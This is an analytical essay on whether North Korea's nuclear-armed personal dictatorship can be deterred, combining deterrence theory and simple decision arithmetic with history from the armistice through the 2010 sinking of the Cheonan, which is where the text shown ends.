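# North Korea's nuclear arsenal and whether a small, isolated personal dictatorship can be deterred

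## What deterrence requires and why North Korea is a hard case

North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, is a one-party state of about 26 million people on the northern half of the Korean Peninsula. It was founded in 1948 in the zone that Soviet troops had occupied after the Second World War. Two years later its leaders tried to unite the peninsula by force, which began the Korean War. An armistice stopped the fighting in 1953, but no peace treaty has followed. One family has ruled throughout: Kim Il Sung until his death in 1994, his son Kim Jong Il until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong Un since then. North Korea's main adversaries are South Korea, whose economy is roughly fifty times as large; the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops in the South; and Japan.

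North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by the end of 2017. Its leaders have often threatened to use nuclear weapons but have never done so. The country is still building its arsenal, and in late November 2026 Kim Jong Un called for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*. These are shorter-range weapons, usually of lower yield, meant for use in or near a battle. Explaining what has held the Kims back, and judging how far anyone can rely on it, depends partly on history and partly on what deterrence is and what it requires.

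### Deterrence, compellence and the American promise

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from restraint. A defender can make an attack likely to fail (deterrence by denial) or threaten to retaliate whatever happens on the battlefield (deterrence by punishment). South Korea's front-line defences are meant to deter by denial, while the threat to destroy the Kim regime is meant to deter by punishment. North Korea also deters its adversaries. *Deterring a Nuclear North Korea* (Roehrig and Logan, 2024) cites an estimate from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that North Korean artillery and rockets could cause more than 100,000 casualties in an hour.

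Compellence is the use of threats to make an adversary do something, such as grant a concession. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, classes preventing an invasion of the South or the use of a North Korean bomb as deterrence, and ending missile tests or removing the arsenal as compellence, because these require a change to the status quo. Demanding that North Korea not have a bomb was deterrence until 2006 and has been compellence since. Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. A ruler who hands over his weapons has to back down in public, which refraining from an invasion does not require. Cohen (2017) argues that North Korea itself practises nuclear compellence, and that such threats rarely change the status quo but tend to cause crises.

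The American promise to defend South Korea and Japan is a case of extended deterrence. A state is less certain to fight for an ally than for itself, and doubt about the American promise has grown with the range of North Korea's missiles. For some sixty years, the United States could have defended South Korea without risk to its own territory. In March 2026, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told a Senate committee that North Korean intercontinental missiles can reach the United States, as reported in Korea Daily's *North Korea ICBM can strike U.S. mainland, intelligence chief warns* (2026). An American president might therefore be unwilling to defend Seoul if doing so could mean losing San Francisco.

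Stationing troops in South Korea is the traditional way to make the American promise to defend it credible, since ships and aircraft can leave a crisis quickly and a garrison cannot. But the terms of that promise are changing. *Pentagon foresees ‘more limited’ role in deterring North Korea* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gives South Korea "primary responsibility" for deterring the North, with "critical but more limited" American support. The Korea Times (2026) expected the document to speed up talks on freeing the US troops for other tasks and on handing wartime command of the allied forces to Seoul. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis had already described South Koreans' worry that the United States might answer even a nuclear attack with conventional weapons alone. Such worries are a poor guide to what Pyongyang thinks, though. Denis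 Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, reckoned that it took only 5% credibility to deter the Russians but 95% to reassure the Europeans.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The United States clearly has it, and North Korea is trying to get it, partly with submarines. A state without it has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, so the weakness of a small arsenal also endangers its owner's enemies.

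### Demand, threat and assurance

According to Roehrig and Logan, deterrence requires a clear demand, a credible threat and a credible assurance. The party under threat judges all three. Even a firm warning from Washington fails if Kim Jong Un does not believe it, or if it convinces him that he will be attacked whatever he does.

A demand is clear if the target understands it and could plausibly meet it. Officials and analysts often lump nuclear tests, missile launches, hacking, exchanges of gunfire and rude statements together as "provocations". In 2023 a South Korean defence minister promised to punish the North "immediately, strongly and until the end" if it provoked the South, without making clear which acts would count. A long list of red lines weakens the ones that matter and commits the defender to threats it will not want to carry out.

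A credible threat needs both capability and resolve. Capability is easier to judge. North Korea has some 1.2 million people under arms, but many of its tanks and aircraft are Soviet models from the 1950s and 1960s, and it would struggle to supply a major operation for more than 30 to 60 days. Resolve is harder to judge because, as Daniel Ellsberg argued while an analyst at RAND, carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it, which makes the threat hard to believe. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists ways around this problem, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. The second is relevant to the Kims, whom Western newspapers have often called mad. A truly irrational ruler would be close to impossible to deter because threats would not affect his decisions, but one who only seems irrational may find it easier to make his own threats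 believable. Jung Pak, a former CIA analyst, wrote in 2020 that the US intelligence community had firmly concluded that Kim Jong Un is rational.

Credible assurance is the requirement policymakers most often neglect. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries a second message, "And if you stop I won't." Without that assurance, the target is, in Pauly's phrase, "damned if they do, and damned if they don't". Greater power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so.

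Pauly argues that the allies undercut their own assurance in Korea by demanding denuclearization, because "disarm or we will hurt you" contradicts "we will not hurt you unless you attack". He concludes that the demand makes war more likely. The logic is sound, but its practical importance depends on whether Kim still hears a threat of force in the demand. There is some sign that he does, or wants others to think so. i24NEWS (2026), in *Kim Jong Un calls for wider deployment of North Korea’s tactical nuclear weapons*, reported that he would treat any attempt to deny his country's nuclear status as a declaration of war. Dropping the demand might not be enough to reassure Kim. Roehrig and Logan concede that Washington and Seoul have at various times cancelled exercises and disavowed aggressive intent without winning much trust. North Korea's state media point to Libya, which agreed in 2003 to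 give up its nuclear programme and whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was overthrown and killed after a Western intervention in 2011.

### When a ruler would attack

A small piece of arithmetic shows why assurance deserves a place beside the threat. Suppose a ruler is weighing an attack that can end only in success or in ruin. Let W be the value of success to him, R the value of ruin, S the value of the status quo (what he expects if he does not attack), and p the chance of success as he sees it. The attack is then worth pW + (1 − p)R on average. It beats waiting when that sum is larger than S, which is the same as

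p > (S − R) / (W − R)

In this example, W is 100 and R is 0. The units are arbitrary and reflect only how the ruler weighs one gamble against another. If the status quo is worth 60 to him, he attacks only when he thinks his chance of success is above 60%. If it is worth 10, he attacks when he thinks his chance is above 10%, even though he faces the same armies.

S is a forecast, and part of it is whether someone will attack him first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, built a closely related rule for the United States and the Soviet Union, based on the fear of being struck rather than the hope of winning. Each side compares three outcomes: no war (N), striking first (F) and being struck first (B). It prefers to strike when it thinks the probability of an enemy strike exceeds (N − F) / (N − B), which Ellsberg called the "critical risk".

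Fear of attack makes a ruler more willing to gamble. Suppose he values secure peace at 60 and being attacked first at 0. If he thinks an attack on him has probability q, waiting is worth 60(1 − q). With no fear of attack, waiting is worth 60. If he thinks the probability is five in six, it is worth only 10, and he will accept a gamble with an 11% chance of success that he would have dismissed before. Military measures that make his defeat more certain do little good if they also persuade him that defeat is coming anyway. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station unprotected missiles in Europe. The missiles would have added little to retaliation because the Soviets could have destroyed them easily, but they would have been useful in an American first strike, so they gave Moscow a reason to strike first.

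The same arithmetic shows how much the American promise to defend South Korea matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kim thinks he has a 50% chance of beating South Korea alone and a 2% chance of beating the alliance. If S is 10, he would attack once he put the chance of the Americans staying out above about 17%. If S is 60, he would not attack even if he were sure they would stay out. On these numbers, his view of the status quo matters more than his view of American resolve.

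Cha (1998), in *Is There Still a Rational North Korean Option for War?*, argued from a low S years before North Korea's first nuclear test. He wrote that war could look rational to Pyongyang, even if victory was impossible, if its leaders saw the status quo as a losing one, and that isolating them would strengthen the motive. Under the rule, this requires either that S has fallen to about the level of R or that the attacker wants something less than victory. Cha and Kang (2004), in *The Debate over North Korea*, agreed that the prospect of defeat had rationally deterred a second invasion. Cha still thought a country with "nothing to lose" could have a bargaining motive for limited violence. Kang put more weight on North Korean insecurity and thought engagement could ease it.

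The rule allows for only two outcomes, but most wars have more, as the stalemate of 1953 shows. It also takes the ruler's beliefs as given, and they may be wrong. In 1950 Kim Il Sung thought his army could take the South before the Americans joined the fight. Pauly adds that personalist dictatorships, in which one leader controls policy and appointments, are prone to misperception. The rule also does not cover wars that nobody chooses, such as one started by a false alarm or by an officer who fires without orders. Ellsberg listed mistaken estimates, impulsive behaviour and unauthorized acts among the reasons deterrence could fail even when the calculation favoured waiting. He thought making waiting much better than striking would reduce these risks too, since a ruler with much to lose takes more care over false alarms and loose control. That is plausible, but a careful ruler who fears losing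 his weapons in a first strike may deliberately loosen his control over them.

### Two kinds of stake

A North Korean ruler's survival stake is what he would lose personally, in life and power, in a war or catastrophe. His stake in the order is what his state would lose in trade, aid, alliances and recognition by breaking international rules. Writers who say North Korea has nothing to lose are usually referring to its stake in the order, but a ruler without trade or allies can still want very much to stay alive and in power.

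Kim's stake in survival is the better documented of the two. According to the US intelligence community's annual assessment, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korean leader has ‘no intention’ of negotiating away nuclear weapons* (2025), Kim sees the weapons as "a guarantor of regime security". American nuclear policy directly threatens that survival, with official reviews in 2018 and 2022 declaring that the regime would not survive any use of nuclear weapons. But dictators also face domestic threats, which bring down regimes more often than foreign intervention does, according to a count cited by Roehrig and Logan. It found that foreign intervention brought down 4% of autocratic regimes after the Second World War, coups 35% and popular uprisings 25%. They also cite a finding that a country in a militarized confrontation is about 60% less likely to face a coup attempt in the following year.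 A dictator intent on survival can therefore have reason to avoid war but keep a confrontation going.

Whether North Korea has a stake in the international order is more disputed. Roehrig and Logan describe an isolated state with "little left to lose diplomatically". Gabbard told Congress in 2025 that Kim was seeking "at least tacit recognition as a nuclear weapons power", which would give him some standing to protect. But in November 2026 Kim rejected the idea of seeking recognition from other countries, according to Zwirko (2026), in *Kim Jong Un inspects nuke facilities, says not seeking 'recognition' from anyone*. Within a week he was on his first state visit to China, which analysts quoted in CBS News' *China rolls out red carpet for Kim Jong Un state visit* (2026) took as a sign that he already had recognition.

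### Four things to deter

The two stakes do not apply equally to everything North Korea might do, so there are four separate questions about deterrence. They are whether North Korea can be deterred from using nuclear weapons, from starting a major war, from making limited attacks such as sinking a ship or shelling an island, and from transferring nuclear technology or material to others.

The demand that North Korea not use nuclear weapons or start a major war is easy to understand, and violating it would put the ruler's survival at risk. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, limited a study of "strategic deterrence failure" to these two acts because deterring every North Korean transgression is not feasible.

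A limited attack is harder to deter because the ruler risks less. Suppose he values his current position at 60 and expects to gain 5 from shelling an island if it goes well and to lose 2 to return fire if it does not. He needs only a two in seven chance of success, about 29%, and neither outcome threatens his life. The defender has to weigh any heavier reply against the risk that North Korea would shell Seoul.

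Transferring nuclear weapons or material is harder to deter because it can happen in secret, and a threat to punish deters little if nobody can tell who the supplier was. But a state's stake in the international order ought to discourage transfer more than other acts, since the likely penalties are sanctions and lost partners. In April 2003, a North Korean diplomat told an American envoy that his government might test its weapons or export them, depending on what Washington offered.

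The evidence on nuclear use also differs from the evidence on limited attacks. North Korea has made no nuclear attack since it first tested a weapon in 2006, which fits equally well with a ruler restrained by threats and one who never saw a reason to attack. Roehrig and Logan raise the same doubt about nuclear tests. The North stopped testing after 2017, but they do not think allied threats were the decisive cause. Limited attacks have occurred, so researchers can study how deterrence failed. An arsenal that protects the regime from invasion may make such attacks safer to attempt, in which case the arsenal would help explain both the success in deterring a major war and the failure to deter small attacks.

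## From the armistice to the first nuclear test, 1953 to 2006

North Korea had no tested nuclear weapon for 53 years after the armistice, yet neither the United States nor South Korea tried to overthrow its government by force. Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons keep the Kim family in power has to explain how it stayed in power through those years without a tested one.

### Deterrence by allies and artillery

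During the Cold War North Korea relied on its allies for protection. David Kang pointed out in *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War* (2003) that the state would have disappeared without Chinese intervention in the Korean War. In July 1961 Kim Il Sung signed defence treaties with both the Soviet Union and China, so an American invasion would have risked war with two great powers. These allies also limited his ability to start a war. Kang argues that after the Sino-Soviet split, neither would risk a conflict in Korea on his behalf.

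North Korea's other protection was the location of Seoul, whose northern districts lie about 30 kilometres from North Korean territory. Most of the North's artillery cannot reach them, but two types can. The Koksan, a self-propelled gun, fires about two rounds every five minutes, and a truck-mounted launcher fires 12 or 22 rockets in a minute or two. *Lost Seoul?* (2025), which models a barrage on the city, starts with 432 of each type. It counts only the 70% near the border, the two-thirds of those that are roughly north of Seoul, and the 80% of those in working order, which leaves about 160 of each.

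Estimates of deaths from a North Korean artillery attack run from a few thousand to 300,000. Part of the gap comes from confusing casualties with deaths. Recent RAND work on an hour-long barrage estimated 87,600 to 130,000 casualties but 6,620 to 10,680 deaths. The Nautilus Institute's *Mind the gap between rhetoric and reality* estimated about 30,000 casualties if the gunners aimed at the city. *Lost Seoul?* gives about 2,600 civilian deaths for an attack during a crisis and 4,600 in the worst case. Its figures are low because, in its scenarios, residents take shelter while South Korean and American fire destroys the guns.

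That model describes today's South Korean army, which is much better at hitting artillery than it was in the 1990s. And deterrence depended on what American presidents and their advisers believed. As late as 2017, Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution until someone could show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first half-hour of a war.

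### Violence short of war, 1968 to 1987

With this protection, the regime used force repeatedly. In January 1968 a commando team reached central Seoul on a mission to kill President Park Chung-hee at his residence, the Blue House. Two days later North Korea seized the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, killing one sailor and holding the other 82 men for eleven months. The United States sent ships and aircraft to the region but did not attack. Its negotiator got the crew back by signing an apology he had already disowned.

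On 9 October 1983 North Korean agents set off a bomb at a mausoleum in Rangoon, Burma, where President Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea was due to lay a wreath. Chun was late and survived, but the bomb killed 21 people, including four of his ministers. On 29 November 1987 two agents left a bomb on Korean Air Flight 858, which exploded over the Andaman Sea with 115 people aboard. One agent survived a suicide attempt and confessed that the bombing was meant to disrupt the coming Seoul Olympics. North Korea denied both bombings. The United States put North Korea on its list of state sponsors of terrorism, but neither it nor South Korea answered any of these attacks with an open military strike.

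Richard Betts, an American political scientist, wrote in 1994 that no other government had provoked its enemies so recklessly for so long, and wondered what such a government would do with nuclear weapons. Kang replied that none of the North's famous provocations involved a general mobilization, which he took as evidence that the regime knew where to stop. He also noted that the North was most aggressive in the late 1960s, when it came closest to matching the South's strength, and became less aggressive as it weakened.

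The 1980s do not fit that pattern well. South Korean income per head was already twice the North's by 1980, before the two deadliest bombings. The Rangoon bombing also does not clearly show that Kim Il Sung knew how far he could safely go. If it had killed Chun, Kim's safety would have depended on the restraint of South Korea's generals. So the regime was willing to murder ministers and airline passengers, and to run some risk of war, long before it had nuclear weapons. Those who blame the arsenal for later attacks need to show that those attacks went beyond what the regime had already done without it.

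### From Soviet training to a weapons programme

The nuclear programme began with Soviet help. *Preparing for the worst* (Sanghoon Kim, 2020) reports that about 30 North Korean scientists and engineers went to a Soviet nuclear institute in 1956, and that more than 300 specialists eventually trained in the Soviet Union. The two governments signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear energy in 1959. Soviet engineers then supervised construction of a small research reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang.

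It is unclear whether Kim Il Sung wanted a nuclear weapon from the start, and Sanghoon Kim thinks there is too little evidence to say. *Saving Socialism*, a study of North Korean newspapers, books and speeches, argues that until the 1980s the nuclear program's aims were industrial isotopes, electricity and prestige. It argues that Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union prompted the turn to weapons.

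North Korea had at least given itself the option of a bomb before Soviet protection began to weaken, so the loss of that protection is unlikely to fully explain its nuclear program. It began building a larger reactor of its own at Yongbyon around 1980, five years before Gorbachev took office, and started it in 1986. The reactor is gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, and it produces plutonium suitable for bombs. It burns natural uranium, so it needs no enriched fuel from abroad. Its design is based on Britain's Calder Hall, which made both electricity and weapons plutonium.

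The Soviet Union recognized South Korea in 1990 and dissolved the next year, and China recognized Seoul in 1992. North Korea lost its subsidies and its nuclear umbrella at the same time. *Saving Socialism* finds three lessons in what Pyongyang published afterwards: build a native socialism rather than import one, keep the army ideologically loyal, and settle the succession within the family. All three concern control at home, and the Soviet Union's tens of thousands of nuclear warheads had not prevented its collapse.

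North Korea's argument for a bomb came from losing Soviet protection and watching American air power. A 2012 North Korean book attributed Yugoslavia's defeat to its inability to hit aircraft flying at 12,000 metres. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons by then, so the book may be better evidence of how the regime justified its decision to build them than of how it reached that decision.

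### The 1994 crisis and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). North Korea put off signing its inspection agreement until January 1992. By then, President George H. W. Bush had announced the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea, the two Koreas had jointly renounced nuclear weapons, and the United States and South Korea had cancelled their main annual military exercise.

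Inspectors soon suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused their request to see two waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended the withdrawal in June. In spring 1994 its technicians unloaded the reactor's spent fuel, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration prepared sanctions and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. Kang cites an estimate that war would have cost more than $60 billion and caused three million casualties, 52,000 of them American troops. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June and Kim Il Sung agreed to a freeze, so Bill Clinton never had to decide whether Seoul's vulnerability ruled out a strike.

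Kim died in July. In October his son's government signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would give up its plutonium reactors in exchange for better relations and light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons. In his half of an article with Cha, Kang tallies what became of the main terms.

| Promise | Who made it | Result by the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Two light-water reactors by 2003 | United States | About four years behind schedule |
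| Formal assurance against nuclear threat or use | United States | Not given |
| Freeze the reactors, and dismantle them once the new ones were complete | North Korea | Frozen until December 2002 |
| IAEA monitoring of the freeze | North Korea | Allowed until December 2002 |
| Progress towards normal political and economic relations | Both | Some US trade restrictions eased |
| Liaison offices in the two capitals | Both | None opened |

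Kang concluded that Washington had broken both the letter and the spirit of the Agreed Framework, and that the deal had collapsed well before 2002. Cha accepted that the Americans were late in meeting their commitments, largely because a hostile Republican Congress took office soon after the signing, but he distinguished between carrying out a contract negligently and secretly breaking it. He meant North Korea's uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, which Kang left out of his tally. The Framework dealt directly with the plutonium plants at Yongbyon, but Cha pointed out that it also referred to the inter-Korean declaration, which banned enrichment.

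The Agreed Framework collapsed over uranium enrichment. In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret enrichment programme. The intelligence included reports that North Korea had bought high-strength aluminium and traded missiles for Pakistani centrifuge technology. The officials denied having such a programme, but the next day a vice foreign minister said that North Korea was entitled to one and considered the Framework void. Pyongyang later denied that he had admitted having one, though in 2010 it showed visiting Americans an enrichment plant.

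Kang thought the programme was a response to American hostility and that Pyongyang would trade it for security. Cha replied that it had begun before George W. Bush took office, while North Korea was receiving South Korean aid. In November 2002 the consortium building the reactors stopped deliveries of fuel oil. In December North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, the first state to do so, but said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons". Cha observed that one or two of these steps would have been enough to start a negotiation.

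Narang and Vaddi (2025) support Cha's view. In *The North Korean Way of Proliferation*, they describe a regime that made steady progress towards a bomb while using talks to stall and to test American resolve. Their account fits 2003 better than the years before it. From 1994 to 2002, North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon, which inspectors were monitoring. Such a long pause suggests that stalling was not its only aim.

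### The first test

Six countries, including China, began talks in Beijing in August 2003. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons, and the United States said it did not intend to attack. Around the same time, Washington acted against banks and companies it linked to North Korean counterfeiting. North Korea launched a series of missiles in July 2006 and then prepared a nuclear test. *Deterring North Korea from Using WMD in Future Conflicts and Crises* attributes the escalation to domestic politics. It argues that admitting to the counterfeiting would have made Kim Jong Il look weak to the country's elites, while a confrontation united them behind him.

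North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Cha, who was then on the staff of the US National Security Council, describes it in *A Decade of North Korean Nuclear Tests* (2016), published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Pyongyang warned the Chinese, who warned the Americans, and Cha had about 45 minutes' notice. The explosion caused a magnitude 4.2 tremor and had a yield of about 500 tons of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Because the yield was so small, some suspected conventional explosives until American aircraft collected radioactive gas. Cha calls the test only partially successful.

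South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, feared that the United States would attack after the nuclear test. The United States instead went to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions, and then returned to negotiations. China was furious and voted for the sanctions but did not abandon North Korea. Kim Jong Il had done what his enemies and his patron had most wanted to prevent, and he survived with only modest penalties. His new device can hardly explain his survival, since he had no proven means of delivering it.

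### Would deterrence last? Cha against Kang

By then Cha and Kang had disagreed for several years about where these events would lead. Two chapter titles in the later edition of their book, Cha and Kang (2018), summarize the disagreement: "Weak but Still Threatening" and "Threatening, but Deterrence Works".

Kang began by listing the times scholars had wrongly expected a North Korean invasion. They had expected one after the 1961 coup in Seoul, American troop withdrawals in the early 1970s, Park's assassination in 1979 and another coup in 1980, and during the protests of 1986–87 and the nuclear crisis. Many relied on theories of preventive war, in which a state attacks before it loses its lead, but North Korea never had a lead. Its national product was $1.52 billion in 1960, compared with the South's $1.95 billion, and was about half the South's by 1970. Kang asked why North Korea would attack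 when its economy was one-twentieth the size of the South's if it had not attacked when it was three-quarters the size.

Cha answered that the balance of forces leaves out how a ruler sees his future. He expected the North to use limited violence, rather than invade again, to create a crisis that others would make concessions to end.

In terms of the decision rule from the previous section, Kang and Cha disagree about S, the value of the status quo to Kim Jong Il. With success again worth 100 and ruin 0, suppose Kim gives himself a 2% chance of conquering the South. He should invade only if S is less than 2. Kang thought it was far higher. Kim was freeing some prices, opening economic zones and seeking diplomatic ties, which he would be unlikely to do if he expected to fall. He could also look at Cuba and Libya, whose rulers had survived decades of American pressure, though Libya's Muammar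 Gaddafi was later overthrown in 2011. Cha thought S was falling, and if it fell to 1, even a 2% chance of success would be enough for the rule to favor invasion.

The 1990s tested the idea that desperation leads to invasion. North Korea lost its patron and its founder, and a famine killed nearly 600,000 people, by the count in *Saving Socialism*. In 1997 a panel of CIA experts predicted collapse within five years. If the ruler was ever going to see his position as no better than ruin, it should have been then, but the regime did not invade. The country's misery turned out to be a poor measure of its ruler's desperation. Kim Jong Il ate well throughout the famine and may never have valued his position as low as outsiders did.

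Cha's claim about limited violence needs a different sum. Suppose a small attack will win a concession worth g unless it escalates into a ruinous war, which happens with probability e. With ruin at 0, the attack is worth making when (1 − e)(S + g) > S, which is the same as

e < g / (S + g)

To win a concession worth 5, a ruler who values the status quo at 60 will accept a risk of war of up to about 8%, while one who values the status quo at 10 will accept up to 33%. Decline can therefore make small attacks more attractive without making invasion any less foolish.

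Kang predicted that North Korea would not start a major war, and would not use nuclear weapons even if it deployed them. Both predictions have held through 2026. Cha was more accurate about limited force. Kang wrote that military subversion had disappeared by the late 1980s, but Cha could cite submarine incursions and attacks on South Korean naval vessels during the years of engagement, and more serious attacks followed in 2010. Cha was also right about the nuclear programme. In 2004 Kang argued that if North Korea really wanted nuclear weapons it would have built them long ago, while Cha expected it to amass a mid-sized arsenal and then bargain from strength. Kang's remedy, a formal non-aggression pact, remains untested because Washington never signed one.

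Cha and Kang also disagreed about why the regime wanted a bomb. Cha argued that it did not need one for defence, because a shell could land in Seoul within 57 seconds and missiles could reach Japan in ten minutes. Kang took the regime's fear of attack seriously because American officials talked openly of regime change. If the artillery was as weak as *Lost Seoul?* now suggests, Kang's view is somewhat stronger. North Korean commanders knew the state of their guns better than the Pentagon did, and may have doubted that the United States would keep believing the threat to Seoul.

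Cha's policy views changed less between 1998 and 2004 than they seemed to. In 1998 he recommended engagement with conditions because he worried about what isolation might provoke. By 2004 he favoured isolation unless Pyongyang dismantled the enrichment programme. He reasoned that engagement had been a way to find out what the regime wanted, and that he now knew. He still thought isolation could provoke war, but considered it less likely to do so than the other coercive options.

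### Missiles and a reactor for sale

In April 2003 North Korea threatened to export its nuclear weapons. It already had a long record of selling arms, including missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. In December 2002 a boarding party in the Arabian Sea had found missiles bound for Yemen aboard a North Korean ship, and the United States let the cargo go because no law forbade the sale.

The most serious known transfer was to Syria. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. Seven months later, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials explained why they thought it had been a reactor built with North Korean help. Photographs from inside showed a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor whose fuel and control-rod openings resembled Yongbyon's,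 and only North Korea had built that type in the previous 35 years. Senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, and one photograph taken in Syria showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the chief of Syria's atomic energy commission. North Korea had bought equipment for an undisclosed Syrian site in 2002, and a cargo had probably gone from North Korea to al-Kibar in 2006. The officials said North Korea's motive was "cash".

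They were unusually open about their doubts. They had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that the two countries had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade. Their confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this reactor was medium at the time of the strike, and rose afterwards when a North Korean delegation met the Syrians involved. They had low confidence that it was for weapons, because they had not found the rest of a weapons programme. Crail (2008), in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, noted that a source of fuel and a plant to separate plutonium from it were both missing. Syria denied that the building was a reactor. A post on Arms Control Wonk (2008) accepted that North Koreans were involved but argued that the case for the importance of their help relied too heavily on the building's likeness to the Yongbyon reactor, which was itself largely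 a copy of older designs.

The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 eventually let inspectors in. In September 2026 the IAEA established that Syria had hidden a reactor under construction, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store (Liechtenstein, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The agency's chief said the reactor was nearly complete and could have made material for weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). Inspectors also found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, 55 tons of it in fuel rods (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). This fills the first of Crail's gaps. It also strengthens the link to North Korea a little, since Yongbyon burns the same kind of fuel and holds about 50 tons of it. But matching fuel does not identify the supplier, and the visits,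 the purchases and the photograph remain better evidence of who that was.

North Korea faced almost no penalty for its nuclear transfer to Syria. Israel bombed Syria but did not attack North Korea. The White House called the transfer a "dangerous manifestation" of North Korea's weapons programme but continued the six-party talks, the Associated Press reported in *White House* (2008). In October 2008 it took North Korea off the terrorism list in return for promises about inspecting its plutonium programme.

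On the day of the 2006 test, Bush warned that the United States would hold North Korea "fully accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material. Five days later the Security Council banned it from exporting nuclear technology. North Korean nuclear officials were still in the area of the Syrian reactor both early and late in 2007. Bush could say that his warning did not cover a reactor, which was neither a weapon nor material, but his response would have shown a supplier that selling one was fairly safe. No public evidence shows that North Korea has sold a finished bomb, or the plutonium or highly enriched uranium to make one. The warning may have helped prevent such a sale, but North Korea also had very little plutonium to spare in 2007.

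## Attacks on South Korea below the level of war, 2006 to 2015

In 2010 North Korea killed 50 South Koreans in two attacks, more than in any year since its agents bombed an airliner in 1987. It had tested two nuclear weapons by then, and several analysts concluded that the arsenal had made limited violence safer for the regime. That may partly explain the attacks, but the lethal ones stopped after 2010 while the arsenal kept growing.

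Both attacks took place in the Yellow Sea near the Northern Limit Line. The 1953 armistice left five islands close to the North's coast under the United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, but set no boundary at sea. The Command drew the line itself. North Korea disputes it and in 1999 declared another line further south. According to *The Yeonpyeong Island Incident* (Bermudez, 2011), the most numerous and violent naval clashes since the armistice took place around these islands. In November 2009, South Korean patrol boats badly damaged a North Korean patrol boat there and killed a sailor.

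### The sinking of the Cheonan

At 9.22 p.m. on 26 March 2010 an explosion broke the South Korean corvette Cheonan in two, about three kilometres off Baengnyeong Island. The ship sank almost at once and 46 sailors died. An hour and a half later another South Korean warship, the Sokcho, reached the scene and fired 135 rounds at a fast radar contact heading north. The contact turned out to be birds, according to the United Nations Command's *Special investigation of the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010). If it had been a North Korean boat, a fleet commander would have begun retaliating before anyone knew what had sunk the Cheonan.

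President Lee Myung-bak withheld judgment and asked foreign governments to join the inquiry, though polls found that 80% of South Koreans already blamed the North, according to Pacific Forum. Investigators found that the ship's keel had bent upwards and that the dead had fractures but no burns, which fits the shock wave and gas bubble of an explosion under the ship. Simulations indicated that 200 to 300 kilograms of explosive had detonated at a depth of six to nine metres. This evidence ruled out all but two of 15 possible causes, a moored mine and a torpedo. On 15 May trawlers dragging a special net brought up propellers, a motor and a steering section from the site. The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group reported in *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS "Cheonan"* (2010) that the parts matched drawings of the CHT-02D, a torpedo North Korea had advertised to foreign buyers.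 A Korean marking inside, "No. 1", resembled one on a North Korean torpedo the South already held.

The evidence about who fired the torpedo is less direct. A few small submarines and their mother ship left a North Korean base two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it. Submarines from neighbouring countries were all in or near their home ports. Some of this evidence comes from classified material. The United Nations Command judged the evidence strong enough to remove reasonable doubt, but it worked mostly from the first group's reports and briefings, so its verdict is more a review of that group's work than a second investigation.

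Two academics, Lee and Suh, argued in *Rush to Judgment* that neither the hull nor the casualties showed signs of an outside explosion, and that no evidence linked the recovered torpedo to the sinking. They wanted a new inquiry. The investigators defended their findings in the Nautilus Institute's *Response to "Rush to Judgment"*. The most plausible alternative is a mine, which could explain the hull damage, but the torpedo parts and the submarines' movements would then have to be coincidences. North Korean responsibility is still by far the most likely explanation.

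North Korea denied it, as it had denied the bombings of the 1980s. The Washington Times (2010) reported that North Korea threatened "full-scale war" if new sanctions followed. North Korea also offered to send its own inspectors to examine the evidence. South Korea told it to go through the commission that oversees the armistice, but Pyongyang refused and demanded proof "with no shred of doubt".

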